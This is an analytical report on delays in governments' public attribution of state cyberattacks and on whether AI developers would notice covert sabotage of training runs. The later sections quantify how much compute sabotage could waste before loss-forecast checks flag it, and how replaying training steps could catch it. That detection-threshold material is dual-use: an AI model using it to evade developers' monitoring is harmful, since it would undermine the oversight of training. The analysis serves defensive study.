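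Politics may have delayed the American accusation. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) described the White House as very reluctant to criticise Russia. That could explain why it let Britain accuse Russia first, though its own statement was forceful, calling NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack* says instead that the accusation followed months of due diligence. Britain had a different reason to be careful, because this was believed to be the first time it had directly accused Russia of a specific cyberattack, according to International Business Times UK.

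The ransomware disguise explains very little of the 233 days. Specialists had seen through it by the second day, and American officials had done so by 28 July 2017 at the latest. By then, CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, an alert first issued on 1 July, described NotPetya as "more like destructive malware". The alert did not mention Russia until its revision of 15 February 2018, more than six months later. Investigators may have spent some time ruling out criminals, but nothing published suggests that this took months.

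### Penalties and insurance claims

Russia denied the accusation, and the Kremlin's spokesman called it part of a "Russophobic campaign". Russia also pointed to the infected computers in its own country (Meyer, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*, 2018). The White House promised "international consequences", but when a reporter asked what they would be, an official answered, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive, *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018).

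A month later, the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned the GRU. In June 2018 the United States also sanctioned Russian organisations that it believed had helped the hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya*.

The EU condemned NotPetya in April 2018 but took more than two years after that to impose sanctions. In PortSwigger's *Cyber sanctions can send a powerful message*, Schulze blames slow European responses on each member state making its own attribution. The EU also had no system of sanctions for cyberattacks until May 2019, nearly two years into the three between the attack and the sanctions.

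Unit 74455 kept attacking while governments deliberated, and struck the Olympics six days before the British and American statements. An earlier accusation might not have stopped the unit, since it attacked Georgian websites even after the accusation and the American sanctions.

Who was responsible also mattered to insurers, because some property policies exclude damage from hostile or warlike action by a government. The food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich. In June 2018, less than four months after governments had blamed the Russian military, Zurich cited such an exclusion and refused to pay. Mondelez sued, and the two companies settled in 2022. A company with this kind of policy has a financial reason not to help investigators prove that a state attacked it, which could make their work harder.

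The drug company Merck had a larger claim, about $1.4 billion, and its insurers relied on a similar exclusion. In *Merck v. ACE American Insurance*, a New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian accounting-software company, even if a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024, and the courts never had to decide whether Russia was responsible.

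## When governments move from private belief to public accusation

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 233 days in the NotPetya case was spent identifying the culprit and how much deciding to name it. A Dutch case shows the second delay more clearly. On 13 April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four GRU officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. They also found a receipt for a taxi ride from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport, so there was little left to investigate. The Netherlands sent the men home but said nothing in public until 4 October, 174 days later. Although this was a spying operation rather than sabotage, it shows that a government can wait almost six months to accuse a state whose guilt it does not doubt.

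Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* separates the process by which a government works out what happened from the process by which it tries to influence how everyone else understands it. Public accusation is part of the second process.

### Reasons to stay silent

A government can lose intelligence sources by making a public accusation. Hackers who learn that somebody has identified them look for the leak, replace their servers or suspend their operations, and an ally that was watching the same hackers may lose track of them too. The Dutch risked little because they had caught the men in a car. If they had identified them from inside the GRU's own computers, accusing them publicly could have ended that access.

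Getting allies to agree also takes time. The Netherlands and Britain spent the months before October 2018 persuading other governments to support them, and 17 other states and two international organisations did so within a day of the announcement. Egloff argues that such coalitions help governments to be believed when they keep their evidence secret. Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* also quotes a 2018 statement by Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, that an assessment becomes more certain as more states take part in the work. That is true only of states that do some of the work themselves. Five governments that sign after reading the same American report show political support but add hardly any evidence.

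A government that publicly accuses a state then has to act on the accusation, and the accused state may retaliate. Iranian hackers wiped and encrypted Albanian government systems on 15 July 2022. Albania blamed Iran on 7 September and cut diplomatic relations the same day. Within days the hackers attacked Albanian systems again, probably in retaliation for the accusation and the break in relations, according to American agencies. Albania's prime minister later said the government had considered invoking NATO's collective-defence clause and decided against it. A government that isn't ready to act or to face retaliation can avoid both by keeping its conclusion private.

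Egloff notes that victims may also hide an intrusion to protect their reputation or to avoid showing the attacker what they know. An accusation invites questions about the accuser's own conduct, and a state that itself hacks foreign ministries may prefer not to call the practice unacceptable.

Domestic politics can delay an accusation even when the evidence is already public. On 14 June 2016 the US Democratic National Committee and CrowdStrike blamed two Russian groups for breaking into the party's network, and other security companies soon agreed. In August the FBI director drafted a newspaper article blaming Russia, but never published it. The government made its first official statement on 7 October, 115 days after CrowdStrike's. Egloff attributes much of the delay to the administration's fear of seeming to interfere in the election. The GRU had invented a lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0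 to claim the break-in, and no official contradicted the story during the delay.

### Acting before the public has proof

On 24 November 2014, data-wiping malware crippled the computers of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about North Korea. The attackers published stolen films and emails, and on 16 December somebody threatened any cinema that showed the film. Sony cancelled the release the next day. On 18 December the White House said it was considering a proportional response, and on 19 December, 25 days after the attack, the FBI blamed North Korea.

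The FBI said only that the malware, servers and tools overlapped with those in earlier North Korean attacks. Many security specialists, including Schneier, were unconvinced. The United States still imposed new sanctions on North Korea on 2 January 2015, despite the specialists' doubts. On 7 January the FBI's director added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses, which critics immediately disputed too. The United States probably had better evidence than it made public, because Lin notes that it had reportedly placed sensors in North Korean networks before the attack.

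Egloff concludes that the released evidence weakened the government's case because it gave critics specific facts to explain away. That is a fair reading of those few weeks, but the problem may have been releasing only part of the evidence, more than releasing evidence at all. In 2018 American prosecutors published a detailed criminal complaint against a North Korean man, which suggests that they still thought detail would help.

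Europe faced a similar choice in autumn 2026, when hackers interfered with supermarket refrigeration. Saillofest (2026), in *Au moins 15 pays européens ont été touchés par les cyberattaques*, counted at least 15 affected countries by 4 November. A day later Cattler (2026), in *Supermarket Attacks*, called for a coordinated European response but said only that the attacks "may turn out to originate in Russia". Russia called the accusation ridiculous, according to Kitson (2026), in *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*. On 7 November, Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) still left open who was responsible.

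Ten days later, YAC News' *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (2026) reported that France blamed Iran for attacks on 700 French supermarkets, while Poland and Norway blamed actors linked to Russia. YAC News is a minor outlet, so this needs confirmation. If the report is right, either there were two attackers or at least one government accused the wrong state. Spoiled food puts governments under pressure to respond at once, but a joint response is difficult if they disagree about whom to punish.

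### What each response requires

Secret retaliation has the fewest requirements. The head of government and a few advisers have to be convinced, but nobody has to publish evidence or persuade an ally, so the standard of proof is whatever the leader will accept. The government can therefore retaliate soon after privately attributing an attack, but it does so without consulting most of the people who might catch a mistake.

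Every member state has to consent to EU sanctions, and the people sanctioned can challenge them in court, so governments need some evidence they can show. SWP reports that the EU's first cyber sanctions, in 2020, came long after the attacks and relied heavily on reports others had already published, so member states did not have to share much intelligence. The EU had become less cautious by June 2024, when it sanctioned two men whom Ukraine's security service had identified as officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, although no other country had charged or sanctioned them.

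A criminal charge has to name individuals. An American grand jury can indict on the fairly low standard of probable cause, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors normally want enough admissible evidence to win. Intercepted messages may be the best evidence but the hardest to use in court. Prosecutors may also want ministers to stay quiet, because publicly assigning blame before a trial makes it harder to hold a fair trial.

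### What international law asks for

The fourth option is a countermeasure, an act that would normally break international law but that a victim may take to make another state stop its own violation. Disabling the servers behind a continuing attack could be an example. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual rules in 2001. The other state must be legally responsible for the violation, for instance because its officers carried it out or it directed the people who did. The victim's response must be proportionate and must not involve force. Before responding, the victim should call on the other state to stop and should offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect itself.

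None of these rules requires the victim to publish its evidence. In the same 2018 speech, Wright said that states have no legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution, and the United States has taken the same position. UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but this is a voluntary norm. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency" as good policy.

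International law lets a state take countermeasures based on secret evidence, but if it has identified the wrong state, it has itself broken the law, even if it sincerely believed it was right. It may also have to prove its case later, and the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges against a state.

The rules also limit deterrence by punishment. A countermeasure has to aim at ending the violation or obtaining compensation, so a state cannot lawfully use one only to punish an attack that is over. A state can usually expel diplomats or restrict trade without proving a violation, but these penalties are milder.

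### Iran after Stuxnet

Iran's response to Stuxnet is the best test of whether a victim will act without publicly proving its case. President Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had damaged some centrifuges, but Iran made no formal accusation until 16 April 2011. Gholamreza Jalali, the general in charge of the country's civil defence, then said that investigations had traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and demanded an explanation from Siemens. The accusation came 303 days after VirusBlokAda found the malware and more than a year before Sanger's account of the operation. Iran published no evidence that would have convinced a sceptic.

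In December 2011 hackers began flooding the websites of American banks with traffic, occasionally at first and then almost weekly from September 2012. In August 2012 the Shamoon wiper struck Saudi Aramco. Many American officials came to see these attacks as Iran's response. The clearest statement of this view is in an NSA paper from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later. According to the paper, intercepted communications indicated that senior Iranian officials knew about the bank attacks, and that the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector.

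The evidence that Iran attacked the banks is fairly strong. In March 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians who worked for companies serving the Revolutionary Guards, and said they had attacked 46 organisations, mostly in finance. The public case that Iran attacked Aramco is weaker, since American prosecutors have charged nobody over it.

The motive is less certain. "Western activities" could include the killing of nuclear scientists as well as Stuxnet. Joseph Lieberman, who then chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, thought the bank attacks were a response to economic sanctions, which would explain the choice of targets at least as well. The NSA paper notes that the Aramco attack resembled one on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, from which Iran had learned. That earlier attack may have been a separate grievance, or it may only have given Iran an example to copy.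 The hackers said they attacked the banks over an anti-Islamic film and Aramco over Saudi policy in the region.

Stuxnet was probably one of several reasons for Iran's later cyberattacks on American targets. If so, Iran retaliated without proving to anyone who was behind Stuxnet, although it waited at least 18 months after the malware became known. The delay may have had nothing to do with attribution, because Iran also had to build up its hacking forces. Iran denied responsibility for the attacks, so Americans were left to debate its motives.

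### Two Russian agencies and the attack on Poland

On the morning of 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes all the attacks as purely destructive. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked malware designed to erase data.

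Analysts soon disagreed about who was responsible. Reuters' *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in late January ESET linked the malware to Sandworm, a GRU unit, because it overlapped with malware from earlier destructive attacks. Dragos also pointed to a different group from the one CERT Polska later named, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that ESET and Dragos had only moderate confidence in their attributions. On 30 January CERT Polska said that the servers, hijacked routers and traffic patterns closely matched those of a group usually called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Other analysts connect that group with Centre 16, the FSB's signals-intelligence arm.

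ESET's attribution to Sandworm was reasonable, because Sandworm had attacked power grids before and nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to the FSB group. But an attacker's past behaviour is a poor guide when another agency starts doing the same thing. The mistake lasted until at least February, when *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026), a review of EuRepoC's data, still named Sandworm.

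On 13 July 2026, day 196, Britain and EU member states officially blamed Centre 16. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes the accompanying penalties as the first coordinated British and EU cyber sanctions. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) mainly welcomes the EU and NATO statements and does not mention the December attack.

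The British penalties, at least, did not closely match the accusation. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists 24 people and organisations, including GRU commanders, criminals and propagandists, but identifies none of them as part of Centre 16. As with WhisperGate, the exact agency responsible matters less to a government that simply wants to punish Russia.

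The victims could easily have missed part of the operation. At about 7 a.m. on the same day, hackers shut down the steam turbine at a second heating plant. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the shutdown to CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the others, and if the hackers had struck only this plant, the shutdown might still be blamed on the contractors.

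The investigation took more than three months, partly because the plant's staff and the hackers had both destroyed evidence. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the staff reset the controllers to restart the plant quickly, which erased the controllers' logs. The hackers wrecked the device they had entered through and reset the wind farm router they had used to reach that device. The router's old software kept a record of logins through the reset, which helped investigators reconstruct the hackers' route. Restoring service as fast as possible may therefore make an attack harder to attribute.

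### The cases compared

The table gives the number of days from the first damage, with zero meaning the same day. Leaks by anonymous officials do not count as official accusations. Where Ukraine accused Russia well before its allies did, the table gives both dates.

| Attack | Damage began | Detection | First credible technical attribution | Official accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Perhaps 2005 | Unknown, but public only after more than 7,500 | None | None |
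| Stuxnet | Between November 2007 and January 2010 | 140 to 950 until the code was found, 300 to 1,100 until Iran admitted damage | 290 to 1,100, for a shortlist of four states | 440 to 1,250 |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| TV5Monde | 8 April 2015 | 0 | 62 | 3,674 |
| Ukrainian blackout | 23 December 2015 | 0 | 15 | Ukraine 5, Britain 1,520 |
| Triton | 2 June 2017 | At least 63 | 508 | 1,239 |
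| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 0 | 3 | Ukraine 4, Britain and the US 233 |
| Winter Olympics | 9 February 2018 | At most 2 | 615 | 983 |
| Georgian websites | 28 October 2019 | 0 | 115 | 115 |
| WhisperGate | 13 January 2022 | 0 | About 460 | Ukraine 3, Britain 117 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 0 | 35 | 75 |
| Albania | 15 July 2022 | At most 2 | 20 | 54 |
| Norwegian dam | April 2025 | 0 | Unclear | 105 to 134 |
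| Polish energy sector | 29 December 2025 | 0 | 32 | 196 |
| European supermarkets | Autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Reportedly within weeks, with governments naming different states |

In the Sony and Georgian cases, no earlier public analysis clearly identified the attacker, so the government statements fill both columns of the table. For Triton, FireEye traced work on the intrusion to a Russian state research institute in October 2018, and the United States sanctioned the institute two years later. Hackers opened a valve at the Norwegian dam and released water for several hours before anyone noticed, and the head of Norway's security service blamed Russia that August.

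The Viasat case shows that a government may wait weeks to make a public accusation even when it is in a hurry. The Washington Post reported on day 28 that American analysts had concluded the GRU was responsible. SentinelLABS found similarities with earlier Russian malware on day 35, but had only medium confidence in the link. Britain, the EU and the United States accused Russia together on day 75, at least 47 days after the Americans had privately identified the attacker. All three were already openly supporting Ukraine in the war during that wait.

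The order of the events in the last two columns also varies. Ukraine accused Russia of the 2015 blackout ten days before the first credible technical report, and of WhisperGate more than a year before Microsoft identified the right GRU group. A government already fighting its main suspect needs little further evidence to accuse it.

### Four months or fifty

The largest set of figures comes from EuRepoC, whose *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC also has a separate tracker for attributions recorded since 2022. It reports that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but a significant number come much later, and some take 50 months or more.

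The four-month figure is a poor measure of how quickly governments identify saboteurs, because the tracker counts every kind of attribution, including attackers' own claims. Rottinger and colleagues report that 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks they tracked in EU states in 2025 were publicly attributed to criminal groups, which mostly name themselves to extort their victims. These attributions are quick, but they usually do not reveal even a country of origin. In democracies, technical reports, mostly from security companies, are the most common kind of attribution and far outnumber official accusations. The tracker also counts each attribution separately, so if three companies quickly attribute the same attack, it records three short intervals.

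Suppose attackers who claim their own work do so after one month, and governments always take 24 months. If attackers' claims rise from half of all attributions to 80 per cent, the average time to attribution falls from 12.5 months to 5.6, and most attributions come within four months, even though no government has become faster.

Easy cases also lower the average, because analysts can quickly recognise a known group that reuses its tools in a conspicuous attack. The average leaves out undiscovered operations.

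The long intervals mostly come from espionage cases. In the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026), published in July 2026, France accused the FSB of targeting its armed forces ministry's email accounts since 2017. The accusation came more than 100 months after the first intrusions. According to The Record, a French technical report released with the accusation covers events as far back as a 2014 break-in at government ministries. France may have known about the FSB's role for years, since analysts had long linked the group involved, Turla, to Russia.

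### Has official attribution become faster?

EuRepoC finds that the average time to attribution is falling, and SWP cites the EU's quick response to the Viasat attack as part of a trend towards shorter delays. The comparative table also shows delays getting shorter, at least for visible sabotage. The median time to the last accusation listed is 1,111 days for the six attacks between 2014 and 2018, from Sony to the Olympics, and between 110 and 116 days for the six between 2019 and 2025, depending on the date used for the Norwegian attack. Counting Ukraine's own accusations instead gives medians of about 500 days for the earlier group and 90 to 95 for the later one.

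Part of this improvement appears only because the table leaves out attacks that have not yet been attributed. It can include the ten-year delay for the 2015 attack on TV5Monde, but not a 2022 attack that governments will not attribute until 2032. The famous cases are also a poor sample, because a public accusation helps make an attack famous.

But some of the speed-up is probably real. Governments had publicly accused hardly anyone before the Sony attack, and the EU imposed its first cyber sanctions only in 2020. By 2022 they had procedures, experienced partners and years of files on the main Russian and Iranian groups. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave them much less diplomatic reason to hold back. These advantages would be smaller against an unfamiliar group, or against a state that the accusers still hoped to work with.

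Joint accusations remain slow and rare in Europe. Rottinger and colleagues found no joint accusations in 2025 over a specific attack on an EU member state, compared with five over attacks on other countries. When nine EU states joined an American-led statement about pro-Russian hackers that December, Denmark did not join and made its own accusation nine days later. The July 2026 statement on Poland was a clear change, though it took longer than any accusation the table lists for attacks between 2019 and April 2025.

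None of the six later attacks was covert degradation, so the faster accusations do not show that governments would find hidden sabotage sooner. Iran took at least 140 days just to detect Stuxnet, longer than the time from damage to accusation in five of those six cases.

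## Whether an AI developer would notice a sabotaged training run

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, includes "covert operations that degrade training runs" among the ways a state might hold back a rival's AI project. Such an operation would resemble fast16 more than NotPetya, because the developer would still end up with a working model, though it would be finished later or perform worse. The developer's chances of noticing depend on what it measures and how often its training runs go wrong without sabotage.

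### What a developer watches

A language model learns in steps, each of which took about 20 seconds in recent Meta tests. At each step, thousands of chips calculate the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text. The chips then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce the loss. Over weeks, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and engineers watch a plot of it for spikes and plateaus.

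Engineers also track the size of the adjustments to the model, the speed of each machine and any hardware errors. The system periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can return to it after a crash or a mistake. They test these copies on sets of questions, which sometimes reveals a problem that the loss curve did not.

### How often training goes wrong by itself

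Large training runs break down several times a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's newer figures. The rates in the table assume eight GPUs per server.

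| Meta training | Interruptions a day | Per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 8 | 3.8 |
| Later run, about 32,000 GPUs | 9 | 2.3 |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 6.4 |

The formula for counting faults implies that a developer with nine interruptions a day would need about six weeks to notice a 10 per cent rise, while one with 80 a day would need five days. But the formula assumes a steady baseline, and Meta's rate per server fell by about 40 per cent from one run to the next, then nearly tripled in the estimate for the larger cluster. The mix of causes also changed, with faults in devices attached to the servers' internal connections rising from a negligible share to 18 per cent of the total. A developer that moves to a new cluster therefore has no good record of what is normal, somewhat like Iran in 2007.

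Meta, on the other hand, investigated its interruptions thoroughly. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 from the 32,000-GPU run, and only seven are unexplained. Google had even more practice handling them. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on that model family, describes hardware interruptions several times an hour, each of which delayed training by only tens of seconds because the system kept running without the failed machines.

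Faults that don't stop a training run are harder to count, but the time lost to them adds up over several months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) calls them implicit failures, such as a run that slows down or drifts off its expected course with no error message. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance counted 5,948 implicit failures and 38,236 explicit ones over three months, so about one in seven came without a clear signal. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 78 persistent, subtle slowdowns among 3,047 training jobs and describes this kind of fault as unsolved. *GUARD* adds that the usual health checks often miss slow machines because they mainly test whether a machine works correctly.

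### Chips that return wrong answers

Sometimes a chip gets a calculation wrong and reports no error. This is called silent data corruption, and it is the closest accidental equivalent to what fast16 did on purpose. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected it to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to Llama 3's training to it.

Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical problems. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had jumped by more than ten million.

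*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When a run went wrong, engineers usually suspected a software bug and could spend weeks looking for one. In one case they started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked at different steps in at least six. A bug would normally cause problems at the same step each time, so they began to suspect the hardware. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective chips, some of which failed only on particular data.

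Corruption can also leave the loss curve looking normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the loss on faulty hardware stayed similar to the loss on healthy hardware, while the parameters drifted from their correct values. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) observes that silent corruption can resemble harmless numerical noise. An alarm that triggers only when the loss rises fivefold, as ByteDance's did according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, would miss both kinds of corruption.

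### Four kinds of damage

Sabotage could harm a training run in more or less visible ways:

| Damage | Check that could reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster halts | None needed | Seconds to minutes |
| Faults become more frequent | Counting interruptions by cause and by machine | Days to weeks, if the baseline is steady |
| The model learns slightly less from each step | Repeating steps elsewhere, or comparing the loss with a forecast | Hours with repeated steps, weeks or never with the loss alone |
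| The finished model has a hidden flaw | Records of data and code, or audits of the model | Before training at best, after release or never at worst |

These are times until somebody notices the damage, not until they recognise it as deliberate. A halted cluster is an ordinary event. Meta's diagnostic tool analyses a stalled run in under five seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 trials with faults that engineers had introduced. Staff would normally replace the faulty server and restart the run. They would have more reason to suspect an attack if many unrelated servers failed together, or if somebody had also deleted the checkpoints.

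Open destruction can at least lead to a prosecution. *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (每日经济新闻, August 2026) reported on Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of an AI model, in which the court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his company more than 204,000 yuan.

### Comparing the loss with a forecast

Developers often train a series of small models first and use the results to predict the loss of a large one. If the large run does worse than predicted, something may be wrong, but it is unclear how much sabotage this check would reveal.

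Suppose a developer plans a 12-week run and expects the loss to follow

L = 1.70 + 0.20 × C^(−0.15),

where C is the useful computation completed, as a share of the plan. The 1.70 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. At the end of a normal run C is 1, so the developer predicts a final loss of 1.90. Its past predictions have come within 0.01 of the result. All these numbers are invented, but a loss that falls this slowly with added computation is realistic.

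Now suppose that sabotage wastes a tenth of the computation from the first day. C ends at 0.9 and the loss at about 1.903, well within the usual error. If w is the wasted share, the final loss exceeds the error only when

0.20 × ((1 − w)^(−0.15) − 1) > 0.01,

which requires w to be more than 28 per cent. The developer could lose over three weeks of a 12-week run and still see a final loss that looked like a slightly disappointing forecast. A prediction five times as accurate, to within 0.002, would lower the threshold to about 6 per cent, or five days of computation.

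A developer that predicts only the final loss has to finish the run before it can compare the result with the prediction. Predicting the whole loss curve gives earlier warning. The next table assumes that the developer can predict the curve to within 0.01 and that the sabotage starts after the fourth week.

| Computation wasted from then on | When the gap exceeds 0.01 | Computation lost by then |
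|---|---|---|
| 75% | After 2 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 50% | After nearly 5 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 42% | After 8 weeks, at the end of the run | 3.3 weeks |
| 30% | Never | 2.4 weeks by the end |

Waiting longer makes sabotage easier to detect by counting faults, because random variation averages out over time, but it does not help with comparing the curve to a forecast, because an error in the forecast does not average out. The table is somewhat too pessimistic, though, because engineers can also compare the curve with its own recent past. If half the computation suddenly stopped contributing, the curve would probably bend visibly within days, although sabotage present from the first day would not cause such a bend.

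Even if a training run clearly misses its forecast, the cause could be poor data, a badly chosen setting or an ordinary bug, and a developer would reasonably check for those before sabotage. The forecast is also based on smaller runs, and if the same sabotage had affected those, the forecast would already reflect its effects.

### The intern at ByteDance

The best-documented case of deliberate interference with AI training involved an insider, with no known state involvement. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. It had dismissed him in August. The company said online claims of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

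Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reported that an internal ByteDance memo of 5 November 2024 dated the tampering to June and July. The memo said that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources and had significantly disrupted one research project. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He had repeatedly denied involvement, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

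Two years later the former intern, Tian Keyu, gave a different account on a podcast. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), compares it with a document by people who worked on the affected projects. Tian now admits to interfering, but only with the work of another intern, whose treatment of colleagues he disliked. He denies competing for computing power. The document describes damage first to a small research project that used at most 100 GPUs and then to Goku, a much larger video-generation model.

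| Account | How long the interference lasted |
|---|---|
| Tian, October 2026 | About ten days, with some five interventions |
| ByteDance, November 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| Colleagues' document, October 2026 | Four months |

Two of the document's three named witnesses are joint first authors on the Goku paper. 凤凰网科技 checked the witnesses' identities, which supports the document's origin more than its details. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new claims when the report appeared. A court has ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's larger claim. ByteDance has appealed.

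The colleagues say that Goku's training often malfunctioned between May and July 2024. The team read logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. Because the faults came and went, the team couldn't tell from a run's recovery whether a change had worked. Iran's engineers had the same difficulty in the weeks between Stuxnet's attacks. According to the document, Tian took part in these debugging discussions. Wu cites a report that another technical team had also failed to find the cause.

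On 30 July, someone examining a faulty job happened to notice strange changes on one machine to the code that feeds data to the model. Login records showed that, apart from the machine's owner, only Tian had used it. The next day the team found more code in his personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. If the document is right, the team spent up to four months on the problem before finding the altered code, then took about a day to link it to a suspect.

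This is only one case, and the team was training research models, probably with looser controls than a company would apply to its flagship model. But the engineers were skilled, their company had advanced monitoring, and they apparently found the cause by luck.

### Repeating steps on other machines

fast16's victims could have repeated a whole simulation. A developer cannot easily do that with a training run, but it can load a checkpoint and repeat a single step. If the calculation is exactly reproducible, any difference means that one of the machines got it wrong.

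Google did this for Gemini 2.5 whenever a step looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those turned out to involve real corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. Engineers had previously needed many hours to find a faulty machine, and now needed a few minutes. Other recent systems have reported similar gains:

| System | Result | Extra computing cost |
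|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 40 incidents handled at ByteDance, with diagnosis cut from days to under an hour | 3% during the search |
| Lei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* | 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs found in 35 million GPU-hours | 0.86% |
| Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC* | Training stayed close to normal despite artificial faults, on models of about a billion parameters or fewer | 1.65% to 6.76% |

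Lei and colleagues found one incident of corruption for every 1.9 million GPU-hours, which would be one every five days on a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3. Meta recorded one every nine days. Differences in hardware and software could explain the gap, but Lei and colleagues checked continuously and may have caught corruption that Meta's engineers missed.

Checking for errors could take even less extra computation. Park, Kim and colleagues point out in *SpareTrain* that large runs already do part of each calculation twice to save memory, so a developer could compare the two results. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest training step after an alarm limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

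Most of these methods repeat work only after finding signs of a fault, so a careful saboteur's changes might never trigger a check. Repeating steps at random avoids this weakness. If sabotage affected one step in a hundred, a developer that repeated 299 random steps would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected step. At 20 seconds each, the repeats would occupy the whole cluster for less than two hours, under a tenth of a per cent of a 12-week run.

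Repeating a training step on a second set of machines exposes sabotage only if the attacker hasn't also affected that second set. In the ByteDance case, this check would probably have worked if only some machines had the altered code. If the attacker had changed the shared training program or the data, both sets of machines would have produced the same wrong result.

### Making training reproducible

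Two correct runs of the same training step can differ slightly, because chips add numbers in a different order each time and the order affects rounding. To compare runs exactly, engineers must fix the order and every random choice. Zheng and colleagues found that doing this at ByteDance changed the time per step by at most 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

Several developers already train this way. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a run on tens of thousands of chips that finished within 30 days, in which engineers could repeat any step and get exactly the same loss. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability among the company's requirements because it helps engineers test systems and find failures.

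Training runs may be harder to reproduce on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues propose a method for 100,000 GPUs that lets groups of machines drop out and rejoin while the others continue. This raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent, but the amount of data in each step then depends on which machines failed. To repeat a step exactly, engineers would also need a record of which groups took part. Meta's own reproducible tests ran on one server at a time, which is enough to find a bad chip but not an error that arises between servers.

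### Signed records and audits

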